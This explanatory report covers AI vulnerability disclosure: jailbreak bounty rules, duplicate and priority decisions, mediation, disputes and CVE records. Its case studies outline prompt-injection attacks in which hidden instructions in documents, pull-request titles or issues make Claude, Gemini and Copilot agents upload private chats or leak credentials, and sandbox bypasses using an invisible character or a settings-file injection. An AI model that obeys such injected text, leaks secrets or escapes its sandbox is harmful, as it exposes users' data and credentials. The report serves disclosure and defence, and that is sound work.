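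Carnegie Mellon University has connected the form to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's staff can look for the same weakness in other companies' products, assign CVE identifiers and publish notes, so the researcher doesn't have to identify every affected company. But the automatic list depends on knowing which model a product uses, and many companies don't disclose this. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work fuller support for supply-chain flaws, such as those that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data. They also acknowledge that collecting reports of unrepaired flaws in one place could attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store them centrally.

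The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source component, must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component and deal with the vulnerability in its own product. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation with the component's maker. These duties apply from 11 December 2027.

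Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had a separate duty to notify a national incident-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency when they learn that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must send a first warning within 24 hours. The duty applies to attacks already happening, so a researcher's demonstration on her own account wouldn't trigger it.

It is less certain how the Act will apply to AI models. An installed editor such as Antigravity looks like a product under the Act, but a website-only assistant may fall outside it, because the Act covers remote processing mainly where a product needs it to work. Lawyers could also argue about whether a model that an application reaches over the internet is a component. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a susceptibility that an attacker can exploit, which would make it harder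 for a manufacturer to dismiss the ticket leak as an issue with the model.

The forwarding duty is owed only to the component's maker. If one of the ten companies found the hidden-character weakness and the model counted as a component, that company would have to tell the model maker but not the other nine.

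## How do bounties for jailbreaks decide who was first?

General bounty programmes exclude jailbreaks partly because nobody has a good way to tell one from another. A dedicated bounty avoids this problem by giving every jailbreak the same test. The company names a model, writes a fixed list of forbidden questions, decides how to mark the answers, and announces when testing starts. It can then compare two jailbreaks by how many questions the model answers, even if the prompts have nothing in common.

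Jailbreak bounties usually pay for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that works across many forbidden questions. "First" can then mean the first person to pass the bounty's test on those questions. But two people may pass with the same method, or one person may find the method and another may make it work on every question.

### OpenAI's races

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) took applications from 25 August to 15 September 2025 and began testing the next day. It offered $25,000 to the first participant to find one prompt that made GPT-5 answer all ten questions about biological and chemical safety, starting from a new conversation and without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would earn $10,000. OpenAI offered the same prizes for a ten-question challenge on its ChatGPT agent.

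The larger prize is for a single prompt that works on all ten questions. That is more dangerous than ten separate jailbreaks, which each get past the safeguards on one question, because it will probably work on an eleventh question too. OpenAI didn't specify whether "first" meant the time a team submitted its entry or the time OpenAI confirmed it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five questions, all on biology, and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It again offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, but dropped the separate prize for using several prompts. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026).

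The number of questions affects how hard it is to win. If a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it has about a 33% chance of working on all five questions in one run and about an 11% chance of working on all ten. The five questions may have been harder, though, and a team that can try repeatedly has a better chance of winning than these figures suggest.

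On 9 July 2026, before that round ended, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a continuing private programme that would also cover GPT-5.6 and later models. It doubled the reward to $50,000 and offered it for "a universal jailbreak", without saying it had to be the first. OpenAI may now pay every team that passes, which would suit a programme with no end date, or it may have kept the requirement to be first in the detailed rules that participants receive.

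OpenAI didn't say in the July announcement whether anyone had won an earlier round. Participants probably can't say either, because they sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers every prompt, answer and finding.

### Anthropic's sliding scale

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each "novel, universal jailbreak" of its Constitutional Classifiers. An earlier round, which tested filters Anthropic had not yet released, offered up to $15,000. The current programme has no closing date. Accepted researchers sign an NDA and receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with its current filters.

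Being first matters less in Anthropic's program than it did in OpenAI's early rounds, because the program continues after someone wins. Anthropic bases each reward on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, which it grades with an internal rubric. It decides at its sole discretion whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information to qualify.

Anthropic's published rules don't define "novel" or explain what happens when two participants send the same jailbreak. One stated aim of the programme is to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public, but these are hard to call novel. Someone who reports a working jailbreak they found on social media would probably earn nothing, even though the report would help Anthropic.

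#### An unpaid channel for cyberattacks

Anthropic handles jailbreaks for cyberattacks differently. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past some safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that a new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also opened a HackerOne channel for reports of other cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

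Anyone can report a jailbreak to Anthropic through that channel without signing an NDA, but reports earn no payment, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Without a reward to divide, Anthropic has much less need to decide who was first. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to AI companies himself, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

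Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 to decide which reports of cyber jailbreaks are urgent. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for ease of access. Publication therefore raises a jailbreak's severity on this scale, but it probably disqualifies a jailbreak from a reward in the biology programme. Both rules make sense, because a company should quickly fix what attackers already have but learns little from a repeat report.

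Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. This is weak evidence that the safeguards would hold. Anthropic released the model on 9 June and suspended it on 12 June, so the public had only about three days to look for one.

### Splitting the money at 0DIN

Mozilla's 0DIN buys flaws in generative AI models made by many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Under terms last updated on 2 October 2026, a finding must be original, unreported, not public, and effective against the latest generation of the model. A researcher can first send a short summary that lists the affected models, and 0DIN replies within three business days, saying whether the finding is in scope and what reward is likely. 0DIN presumably treats a technique that works on several models as one finding, since one summary can list them all.

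0DIN has the most detailed published rules for duplicate jailbreaks, and they depend on severity:

- **Medium or higher.** Researchers whose duplicate reports arrive within seven days of the first split the bounty. If one report is better, they split the amount that the weaker report deserves, and the author of the better report gets an extra prorated payment.
- **Low.** The first reporter gets the full bounty, the second gets 50% and the third gets 20%. Later reporters share only the credit. Nobody qualifies if the flaw was public, or the model's maker already had a report of it, before the submission.

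Suppose 0DIN receives two reports of the same jailbreak that would earn $2,500 and $1,500 on their own. Each researcher gets $750, half of the lower amount. The researcher with the better report also gets a bonus, but 0DIN doesn't give the formula. That researcher would get $1,250 in total if the bonus were half the $1,000 difference between the two amounts, or $1,750 if it were the whole difference.

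Under these rules, a researcher who reports a duplicate of a serious jailbreak on the eighth day apparently gets nothing, while the second person to report a minor one gets half the bounty, with no stated deadline. The difference matters because many jailbreaks are close to the line between the two groups. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists a starting reward of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safeguards, and the terms cap low-severity rewards at $500.

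0DIN can check its own database for earlier reports, but it can't see which jailbreaks Anthropic or OpenAI has received privately. It contacts the model's maker only after agreeing on a contract with the researcher, so it could pay for a jailbreak that the maker already knows about.

### Drawing lots at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro. Contestants get three ten-minute attempts to attack fully updated products on site. The May 2026 contest in Berlin included coding agents, offering $40,000 for breaking into Claude Code or Codex and $30,000 for the editor Cursor. An entry had to run the attacker's code outside the agent's sandbox and permissions. A jailbreak that crossed no security boundary was out of scope.

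If several people register for the same target, the organisers randomly draw the order of their attempts, and the first to succeed wins the full prize. A team that found a bug in January can therefore lose to one that found it in May. The draw is arbitrary but public, so nobody has to trust a company's private record of earlier reports.

The organisers may reduce the prize if they or the product's maker can show that somebody had already reported the bug. They call a match with a known bug or an earlier contestant's bug a *collision*. The table combines the prizes in the contest rules with the results in Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, and in the posts by Childs and Childs from the second and third days. Developers use LiteLLM to connect to language models and Ollama to run them.

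| Product | What the entry collided with | Full prize | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A bug that Anthropic already knew about | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Claude Code | A bug from an earlier attempt | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Claude Code | A previously disclosed bug | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Codex | A bug that OpenAI already knew about | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| LiteLLM | Previously known bugs | $40,000 | $8,000 |
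| LiteLLM | One bug from an earlier attempt | $40,000 | $17,750 |
| Ollama | One bug from an earlier attempt | $40,000 | $28,000 |

All three successful attacks on Claude Code were collisions, so no team won the full prize. In the Claude Code and Codex cases, a collision seems to have halved what a new bug would have earned. The Codex payment looks harsher when compared with the $40,000 that another team had already won, but later teams with new Codex bugs earned only $20,000. The other payments don't follow that pattern, and the rules let the organisers decide the size of the reduction.

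A contestant whose bug was already known still earns something, unlike most people who submit duplicate bounty reports. She has built a working attack on a current product, and the maker learns that its known bug is exploitable. The organisers can also judge fairly well whether two bugs are the same, because each winner immediately hands over the working attack and a paper explaining the faulty code. Jailbreaks are harder to compare because there is no faulty code to identify.

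### Six answers and ten

Suppose two teams independently discover the same jailbreak method. On Monday, Team A submits a version that gets the model to answer six of the ten forbidden questions. On Thursday, Team B submits a version that gets it to answer all ten with a single prompt.

| Programme | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 round | A smaller award, if OpenAI chooses | $25,000, if no team had already passed |
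| OpenAI, continuing programme | A smaller award, if OpenAI chooses | $50,000, if it passes the current exam |
| Anthropic | **Unclear**; six answers may not make it universal | Up to $35,000, if it is still novel |
| 0DIN, both reports medium or higher | Half the value of its own report | The same amount, plus a bonus |
| 0DIN, both reports low | The full bounty | Half the bounty |
| Pwn2Own | Nothing; out of scope | Nothing; out of scope |

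OpenAI's rules give the clearest result because the method doesn't matter, only that Team B passed and Team A didn't. Team A may have done the harder part of the work, but the rules don't entitle it to a share of the bounty. A team like this would do better to keep a partial jailbreak to itself until the jailbreak works on every question, which leaves the weakness open for longer. If Team A does report early, OpenAI might repair the model before Thursday and cause Team B's entry to fail. OpenAI's published rules don't specify whether it leaves the model unchanged during a round.

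For Anthropic, the outcome depends on whether "novel" describes the method or the result. If it describes the method, Team A's report could make Team B's jailbreak a duplicate, even though only Team B's clearly qualifies as universal. If it describes the result, Team B should be paid in full. Replaying attacks after a repair could also help. Anthropic could train a filter on Team A's six successful conversations, then rerun Team B's prompt. If the model still answers the other four questions, Team B has found something beyond what Team A reported.

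0DIN's rule for serious jailbreaks seems the fairest here because both teams earn money for the shared method, and Team B earns more for making it work on everything. Its rule for minor jailbreaks pays the weaker report twice as much as the stronger one. 0DIN also hasn't published a rule for cases where it rates Team A's report low and Team B's medium, which could easily happen because Team B's jailbreak covers so much more.

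### What the secrecy costs

In *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI) consider how far ordinary vulnerability disclosure can help with jailbreaks, which they call safeguard bypasses. They broadly welcomed the bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised companies to define the scope clearly, deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique IDs. Professional Security notes that the advice draws partly on AISI's experience judging a contest to attack AI agents.

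Unique IDs would help establish which team got a result first, but the principles Infosecurity Magazine lists don't include a test for whether two bypasses are the same. The agencies also left several questions for further research, including how to handle an attack that transfers between models and how open these programmes should be. They warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work, and that running a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer.

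Barton-Cooper and Gleave are much more critical. They object that a researcher must be accepted into the program, have her work judged by a rubric she can't see, and stay silent indefinitely. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its permission, even after it has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. They also find it unclear whether a participant may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

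Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published jailbreak for biological weapons could help somebody build a weapon, and leaked test questions could let a team tune its attack to them and win with a jailbreak that works on little else. But these reasons are weaker once the company has fixed the jailbreak, and they don't justify stopping a researcher from privately telling another affected company. Anthropic's own cyber channel lets researchers tell other affected companies privately, and publish after coordinating with Anthropic.

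Secrecy also makes it hard to check a company's decision about who was first. A participant can't find out whether her method is new before she spends weeks on it. If the company says someone else reported it earlier, she may have to take its word for it, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in its published rules to show her the earlier report.

Anthropic publishes an email address for jailbreaks, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they say that people outside the bounties have nowhere safe to disclose a jailbreak for biological or similar weapons. But reports sent to a company's address can go unanswered. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask for programmes that run all year. Anthropic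 and OpenAI already had such programmes for biology when the essay appeared in August 2026, although both are still limited to that subject.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive jailbreaks, grade them against a common standard, notify every affected company at once, and pay researchers from a fund that the companies share. Researchers could then report a jailbreak once without choosing between companies. Reports that now go to separate private programmes would join one queue, and many more of them would turn out to be duplicates. They don't propose a rule for dividing the reward. 0DIN's seven-day split, applied equally to minor and serious jailbreaks, would be a reasonable place to start.

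## How can a researcher contest a decision, and what happens when they do?

A researcher who thinks a company wrongly rejected her report usually has to persuade that same company to reverse its decision. A bounty platform can put her case to the company, and an outside coordinator can publish the flaw, but neither can make the company pay. She can also publish the flaw herself, which puts pressure on the company, but she may lose the reward.

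### The routes, from a reply to a public post

| Route | Who decides | What it can change | Main risk or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with new evidence | The analyst or the company's security team | Status, severity and reward | Few risks, unless she keeps repeating the same argument |
| Platform mediation | The company, after the platform's staff have contacted it | The same things, if the company agrees | Not open to everyone; overuse can end her access |
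| Reward panel | The company's own panel | The payment | The panel has wide discretion |
| Outside coordinator, such as CERT/CC | The coordinator decides whether to take the case and publish | Which companies and users hear about the flaw | No power over the reward |
| CVE request | The organisation that assigns identifiers for the product, often the company itself | The public record | The company may say there is no vulnerability to record |
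| Public disclosure | The researcher | What users know, and how much pressure the company faces | A lost reward, a ban or weaker legal protection |

A researcher should start by replying on the report, because the company can still change any part of its decision there. HackerOne's *How and When to Ask for More Help* lists questions to consider first, such as whether she followed the programme's scope and whether her attack needs extreme conditions to work. Repeating the original report is unlikely to help. If the analyst couldn't reproduce an intermittent attack, the researcher can send a record of every attempt. If the analyst attributed the problem to the model, the researcher can point to a protection in the product that failed.

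Appealing to another department probably won't work. GitLab's support staff can't override triage decisions or give a second opinion, so they use GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* to send people back to the original report. The researcher can ask HackerOne to mediate if she and the triage team still can't agree.

HackerOne's mediators have worked as security analysts, according to its *Navigating Hacker Mediations*, so they can follow a technical argument. HackerOne's *Meeting the Mediation Team at H1-702* describes a typical case, in which a company closed a report as not applicable although the researcher had concrete proof. The mediators look for the points of disagreement and take them to the company. *Hacker Mediation*, an older version of HackerOne's rules, says that mediators can't override a security team's assessment and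 usually can't help once a report has been closed for more than three months.

HackerOne offers mediation only to researchers whose "signal", an average score for how their past reports closed, is above zero. A researcher whose first report is closed as not applicable loses points, so her signal is negative and she apparently can't request mediation over that decision. A first report closed as informative scores zero, which is also too low. This rule keeps mediators from spending time on people who send only poor reports, but it can also exclude a newcomer who accurately reports an AI flaw that appears once in a hundred attempts.

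HackerOne warns that mediation is limited and may take longer in programmes where its own staff don't handle triage. It doesn't offer mediation for Basic programmes unless it manages them.

Intigriti accepts mediation requests in a comment on the report or through its support channels, as Inti explains in *Mediation and compensation process*. Its staff sometimes open a case without being asked.

The only published figure on mediation outcomes comes from HackerOne's Evans, who told TechTarget, apparently in 2022, that the platform had favoured researchers in 74% of "valid mediation requests" that year and at the same rate in 2021. The figure leaves out requests that HackerOne considered invalid and people who never asked for mediation, and it isn't specific to AI. One researcher in the same article complained that HackerOne's staff weren't good enough at mediation and thought Bugcrowd corrected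 its mistakes faster.

If a company accepts a report but the researcher thinks the reward is too low, the dispute is with whoever sets rewards, which at Google is the reward panel. At Microsoft, the severity rating largely determines the reward, so a researcher there would do better to challenge the rating.

A researcher whose report is refused can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which can publish a note even if the company denies that there is a vulnerability, as DeepSeek did when asked about the April 2025 jailbreaks. She can also request a CVE identifier, which creates a public record. Many large software makers assign identifiers for their own products, so she often has to ask the company that refused her. If it refuses again, she can appeal to the organisation that supervises it within the CVE Program. Someone who objects to a published record can ask for it to be tagged as disputed.

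Pressing a dispute has some risks. Companies can ask HackerOne to step in when ordinary discussion with a researcher has failed or when she may have broken the platform's code of conduct, according to HackerOne's *Escalating Code of Conduct Concerns*. A researcher who loses a dispute over a closed report also keeps the lower reputation score. A falling reputation gradually reduces how many reports she can submit, while a high one can bring invitations to private programmes, according to an older HackerOne page, *Reputation*. Some programmes set their own minimum scores. Node.js, which maintains a widely used system for running JavaScript, began to require a HackerOne signal of at least 1.0 after a surge of poor reports. Since 19 February 2026, researchers with no signal have had to contact its security team through Slack instead, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for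 Vulnerability Reports* (2026).

### Five disputes

Outsiders learn about these disputes mostly from the researchers involved, who seldom write about a refusal they agree with. Companies also seldom publicise decisions they have reversed, so the cases below can't show how often appeals succeed.

| Finding | First decision | What the researcher added | Outcome | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
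| Claude uploads private chats to a stranger's account | Out of scope, as a model safety issue | The default network setting allows the leak | In scope five days after the report | A "process hiccup" |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent reveals credentials | Informative; known, and GitHub couldn't reproduce it | GitHub's own code was meant to prevent this | Reopened; $500 | A known limitation, with payment as thanks |
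| Four findings in Microsoft Copilot | Not vulnerabilities | A public post | The refusal stood | The findings didn't meet its criteria |
| A bypass of Claude Code's network sandbox | Duplicate of an internal finding | Users had received no warning | The decision stood | The fix was public before the report |
| A CVE for an earlier sandbox flaw | Issued for a library, not for Claude Code | Most users don't know the library exists | Anthropic refused a second CVE | The root cause was in the library |

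### The leak that Anthropic called a safety issue

Claude can run code in a sandbox, and in October 2025 its default network setting allowed that code to contact only a short list of approved sites, mostly for installing software. Johann Rehberger noticed that the list included Anthropic's API. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack in which hidden instructions in a document make Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it to Anthropic with the attacker's account key. The network setting allows the upload because the address is approved, and the file ends up in the attacker's account.

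Rehberger reported this through HackerOne on 25 October. Within an hour he received a reply that it was explicitly out of scope because it was a model safety issue. He disagreed because the leak depended on a network setting, which Anthropic could change without retraining Claude. He suggested that the sandbox allow connections only to the logged-in user's account.

By 30 October Anthropic had confirmed that leaks of this kind were in scope and that it shouldn't have closed Rehberger's report. According to SecurityWeek, it contacted him after he had published the attack, so publication may have prompted the reversal, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Rehberger limited the risk to users by leaving the exact attack text out of his post.

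Anthropic had a partial defence, because it had already warned in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending information to third parties. It had also advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. But a user who chose the "Package managers only" setting might reasonably have thought it prevented such leaks.

The first decision looks more like an analyst's mistake than a settled policy. In May 2025 Rehberger had told Anthropic about another leak, in which a hijacked Claude Code sent data out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Anthropic quickly rated it high severity and reported it fixed on 6 June, and the flaw got a CVE, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*. Both attacks started with prompt injection and ended with private data leaving by a permitted route. Anthropic's bounty separates faults in its code from faults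 in its model, and an analyst who stops reading at the prompt injection can easily misclassify an attack like this as a model fault.

Rehberger doesn't mention a reward or a fix in his account of the file upload. In January 2026 PromptArmor used the same route to steal files from Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, as Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Anthropic may have fixed the original product by then, but it had evidently not closed the route everywhere.

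### The Copilot findings that Microsoft refused

In January 2026 John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, published four findings about Microsoft Copilot. Microsoft had closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities." Some involved direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt, according to TecnetOne, a security company. HackingPassion, a security blog, also lists a way to bypass file upload limits by encoding the file as text, and a way to run commands in Copilot's sandbox.

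The refusal seems justified for most of these findings. A leaked system prompt isn't a vulnerability under Microsoft's published classification, though the available wording dates from a few months after the dispute. Copilot's sandbox exists to run commands, so running one there would matter only if it reached another customer's data or something outside the sandbox, and neither account describes that.

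The file upload is harder to judge. Russell apparently got past Microsoft's block on certain kinds of file, but Microsoft may have set that limit for convenience rather than security. To show a security problem, he would have needed to demonstrate harm, such as another program opening the blocked file. His full reports may have contained more evidence than the public summaries.

People argued over whether Russell had found security flaws or known limits of language models, though a flaw can be both. About a week after he published, Microsoft patched an attack called Reprompt, which also exploited Copilot's readiness to follow instructions. One click on a link let an attacker keep extracting a victim's files and personal details, even after the victim had closed Copilot. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes cloud security, Microsoft confirmed the patch and business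 customers weren't affected.

Reprompt let an attacker take a victim's private data. Microsoft excludes prompt injection that affects only the attacker, so a researcher in Russell's position would have a much better chance if she showed what an attacker could take from someone else.

### Three payments and no public warning

Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, complained that none of the three companies that paid him for related findings, Anthropic, Google and GitHub, published a security advisory or assigned a CVE at the time.

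His attacks targeted AI agents that work inside GitHub, where programmers store code, discuss problems in "issues" and propose changes in "pull requests". A project can have an agent review each proposal automatically. The agent has to read text from strangers, and it often runs on a machine that also holds the project's passwords and access keys. Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli*, describes three versions:

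- **Claude Code Security Review.** Anthropic's tool put the title of a pull request straight into Claude's prompt. Instructions in the title made Claude run commands and post the project's keys as part of its review.
- **Gemini CLI Action.** An attacker added a false section of "trusted" content to an issue, and Google's agent then published its own API key in a public comment.
- **Copilot Agent.** The attacker hid instructions in part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display. A developer who saw only a harmless request assigned the issue to Copilot, which copied credentials into a proposed change.

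Guan found the Claude flaw first, then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on the others. He concedes that, by default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to automated jobs started by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the project. But some projects do allow it, and they can't rely on anyone noticing the theft. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that an attacker could afterwards change the pull request's title back to something ordinary and delete the agent's comment.

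#### How each company answered

Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could steal anything more sensitive. Guan showed that it could take access tokens. In November Anthropic raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100.

The low payment makes more sense if Anthropic thought people were using the tool in a way it hadn't intended. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and added a warning to its documentation that people should use it only on trusted pull requests. Under its later bounty policy, a report that leads to such a warning may earn the same $100. But Anthropic also changed the product by blocking the command Guan had used to read the keys. Guan says another command gives the same result, and he recommends allowing only the tools an agent needs instead of blocking bad ones individually.

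Google accepted its report and paid $1,337. Nothing in Guan's account suggests that Google resisted.

GitHub first closed the Copilot report as informative. It said that the issue was known and posed no significant security risk, and that it couldn't reproduce the attack. Those reasons could both be true if GitHub knew about the general weakness but couldn't get Guan's version to work, but in that case it dismissed an attack it hadn't tested.

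Guan answered with evidence from GitHub's own software. He reverse-engineered the code that runs Copilot Agent and found a filter with a list of credentials to hide. The filter hid them from the commands Copilot ran, but other processes on the same machine still held them, and Copilot could read them there. He had also bypassed a scanner for leaked credentials and a firewall that restricts network traffic. GitHub could no longer treat the leak as merely an expected result of a model reading untrusted text, because it had built three protections to prevent it.

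GitHub reopened Guan's report and paid him $500 in March 2026. It still called the problem "a previously identified architectural limitation" and described the money as thanks for a thoughtful report. Nobody outside GitHub can check when it identified the limitation.

GitHub now lists known prompt injection techniques as ineligible, including hidden text in issues. It asks researchers to show that Copilot's agent reached something outside its assigned repository, or that its changes bypassed the required review. A researcher with a finding like Guan's should show what the stolen credentials give access to, because GitHub probably won't pay for the hidden text alone.

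#### Why payment didn't settle the matter

Many projects stay on one version of a tool until somebody updates it. Security scanners compare those versions with published CVE records and warn the owner about known flaws. Without a CVE or an advisory, a project using an old version of one of these agents may get no warning. Guan told Lyons he knew some users still had vulnerable versions.

None of the companies answered Lyons's questions before she published in April 2026, so their reasons aren't known. They may have thought that a documented limitation wasn't a vulnerability to record. They may also have worried that an advisory would suggest they had fixed prompt injection when they had only blocked one use of it. Companies with either concern could still warn users that an older version reveals more than the current one.

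The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* attributes the problem to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. That explains only part of it, since Anthropic's DNS leak had received a CVE the year before. Researchers have since found more flaws of the same kind. Microsoft reported that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action could expose a project's secrets when it processed untrusted content. At Black Hat in August 2026, researchers presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that needed only one malicious GitHub issue. All three companies released mitigations, and Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026).

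Anthropic has recorded at least one later attack of this type, but none of the three companies appears to have since published an advisory for Guan's original findings.

### A duplicate decision that Guan accepted

Guan's next dispute with Anthropic was over a bypass of Claude Code's network sandbox. A user can tell the sandbox to allow connections only to certain sites, such as any address ending in a trusted company's name. Guan found that an attacker could put an invisible character in the middle of an address. The filter checked the end of the address and approved it, but the operating system stopped reading at the invisible character and connected to the attacker's site. The bug was an ordinary coding error, although prompt injection could help an attacker exploit it.

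Anthropic closed Guan's report as a duplicate of a finding by its own staff. It told SecurityWeek that the fix had appeared in public code on 27 March 2026 and in Claude Code version 2.1.88 on 31 March (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*). Guan had submitted his report on 3 April. According to *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026), he says the flaw lasted until version 2.1.90 but doesn't dispute Anthropic's timeline.

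The decision therefore seems right under the usual rule. Anthropic already had the information that a bounty pays for and had made the repair before Guan wrote. The public code let him check this without relying on Anthropic's word.

Guan objected that users had no notice. The flaw had existed since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025, so somebody who had relied on it for more than five months might need to replace their passwords. Anthropic pointed out that anyone could view the change in the public code, but few users of a coding tool read changes to one of its components.

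Guan had argued with Anthropic about an earlier flaw in the same sandbox. An empty list of permitted sites should have blocked every site, but the sandbox allowed them all. Anthropic fixed this in November 2025, and the affected library, sandbox-runtime, received CVE-2025-66479. Guan asked for another CVE for Claude Code itself, but Anthropic refused because the root cause was in the library.

Anthropic's refusal fits the CVE Program's practice of counting vulnerabilities by independent fixes, since one change to the library fixed the problem. But Claude Code users might never have heard of sandbox-runtime, and their scanners might not have connected the two. Anthropic could have kept the single CVE and published a notice for Claude Code that referred to it. Guan would apparently have accepted this, since he told Lyons that "the advisory is a must" but that companies could reasonably choose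 whether to issue CVEs.

Anthropic does use CVEs for some Claude Code flaws. Another sandbox flaw let malicious code create a missing settings file with commands that ran outside the sandbox when Claude Code restarted. Its own record, CVE-2026-25725, names Claude Code and the version that fixed the flaw, according to OSV's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json*.

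### Why a researcher often can't check a duplicate

Guan could check Anthropic's claim because the sandbox's code is public. The public record also shows whom Anthropic credited with reporting the earlier flaw. Lyons describes Guan as having found and reported both sandbox flaws, while SecurityWeek says a different researcher found the first. The public advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), credits a GitHub user called bendrucker with reporting the first flaw, though Guan may well have found it independently.

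A researcher who reports a flaw in a hosted assistant rarely has a record of when the product changed, because the company can update it on its own servers without publishing a version number or a list of changes. If her attack stops working, she can't tell whether the company acted on her report or an earlier one, or whether an unrelated update happened to break the attack.

The earlier report behind a duplicate decision is usually private. HackerOne's default disclosure process covers only resolved reports, and a prompt injection can go unfixed for years. The AI company also has a good reason not to show an unfixed flaw to more people. If the company's own staff found the flaw first, there is no earlier outside reporter who can confirm the date.

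On HackerOne, the change in a researcher's score after a duplicate decision may give her a small clue about the earlier report, since the change depends on how that report was closed. But it doesn't show whether the earlier report described the same flaw.

This uncertainty is a problem even if every company is honest. An analyst may mark two reports as duplicates because both mention prompt injection and stolen data, even though fixing one flaw requires a change to image loading and fixing the other requires a change to a web tool. The second researcher could probably spot the mistake quickly if she saw the first report.

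### Ways to make decisions easier to check

#### Showing the date and a summary

The simplest remedy is to show the second researcher the earlier report's arrival date and a short description of it. HackerOne already has a similar option for publishing reports. According to HackerOne, when a researcher and a private programme agree to a "limited" disclosure, other members of that programme can see only the summary and the timeline.

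The summary tells her little new if the two reports match, but it could reveal a different flaw that the company hasn't fixed if they don't. The company could avoid this risk by showing the full report to a mediator, who would tell her only whether the decision was reasonable. This would help newcomers only if HackerOne accepted mediation requests about duplicates from people without a positive signal.

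The summary has to be as specific as a good entry on a list of known issues, and it should name the fix that the company expects to stop both attacks. The researcher can then dispute the comparison, and if the company later ships a narrower fix, she can retest her attack and ask for her reward.

A company could publish a hash of each internal finding on the day its staff record it. The hash wouldn't reveal the finding, but the company could later show the record to a mediator, who could use the hash to confirm that nobody had written or changed the record after the outside report arrived. This would add little work, since the company already keeps the records. The mediator would still have to decide whether the record and the report described the same flaw.

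#### CVE records for AI flaws

A CVE record can show when a company fixed a flaw, which versions it affected and sometimes who reported it. Companies already assign CVE identifiers to some flaws in AI products, including ones that begin with prompt injection.

| Flaw | CVE |
|---|---|
| EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Claude Code leaks data through DNS | CVE-2025-55284 |
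| Claude Code's sandbox treats an empty list as permission for everything | CVE-2025-66479, for the library only |
| Code in Claude Code's sandbox creates a settings file that runs commands outside it | CVE-2026-25725 |
| Claude Code's sandbox misreads an address with an invisible character | None as of May 2026 |
| Guan's attacks on the Anthropic, Google and GitHub agents | None as of April 2026 |

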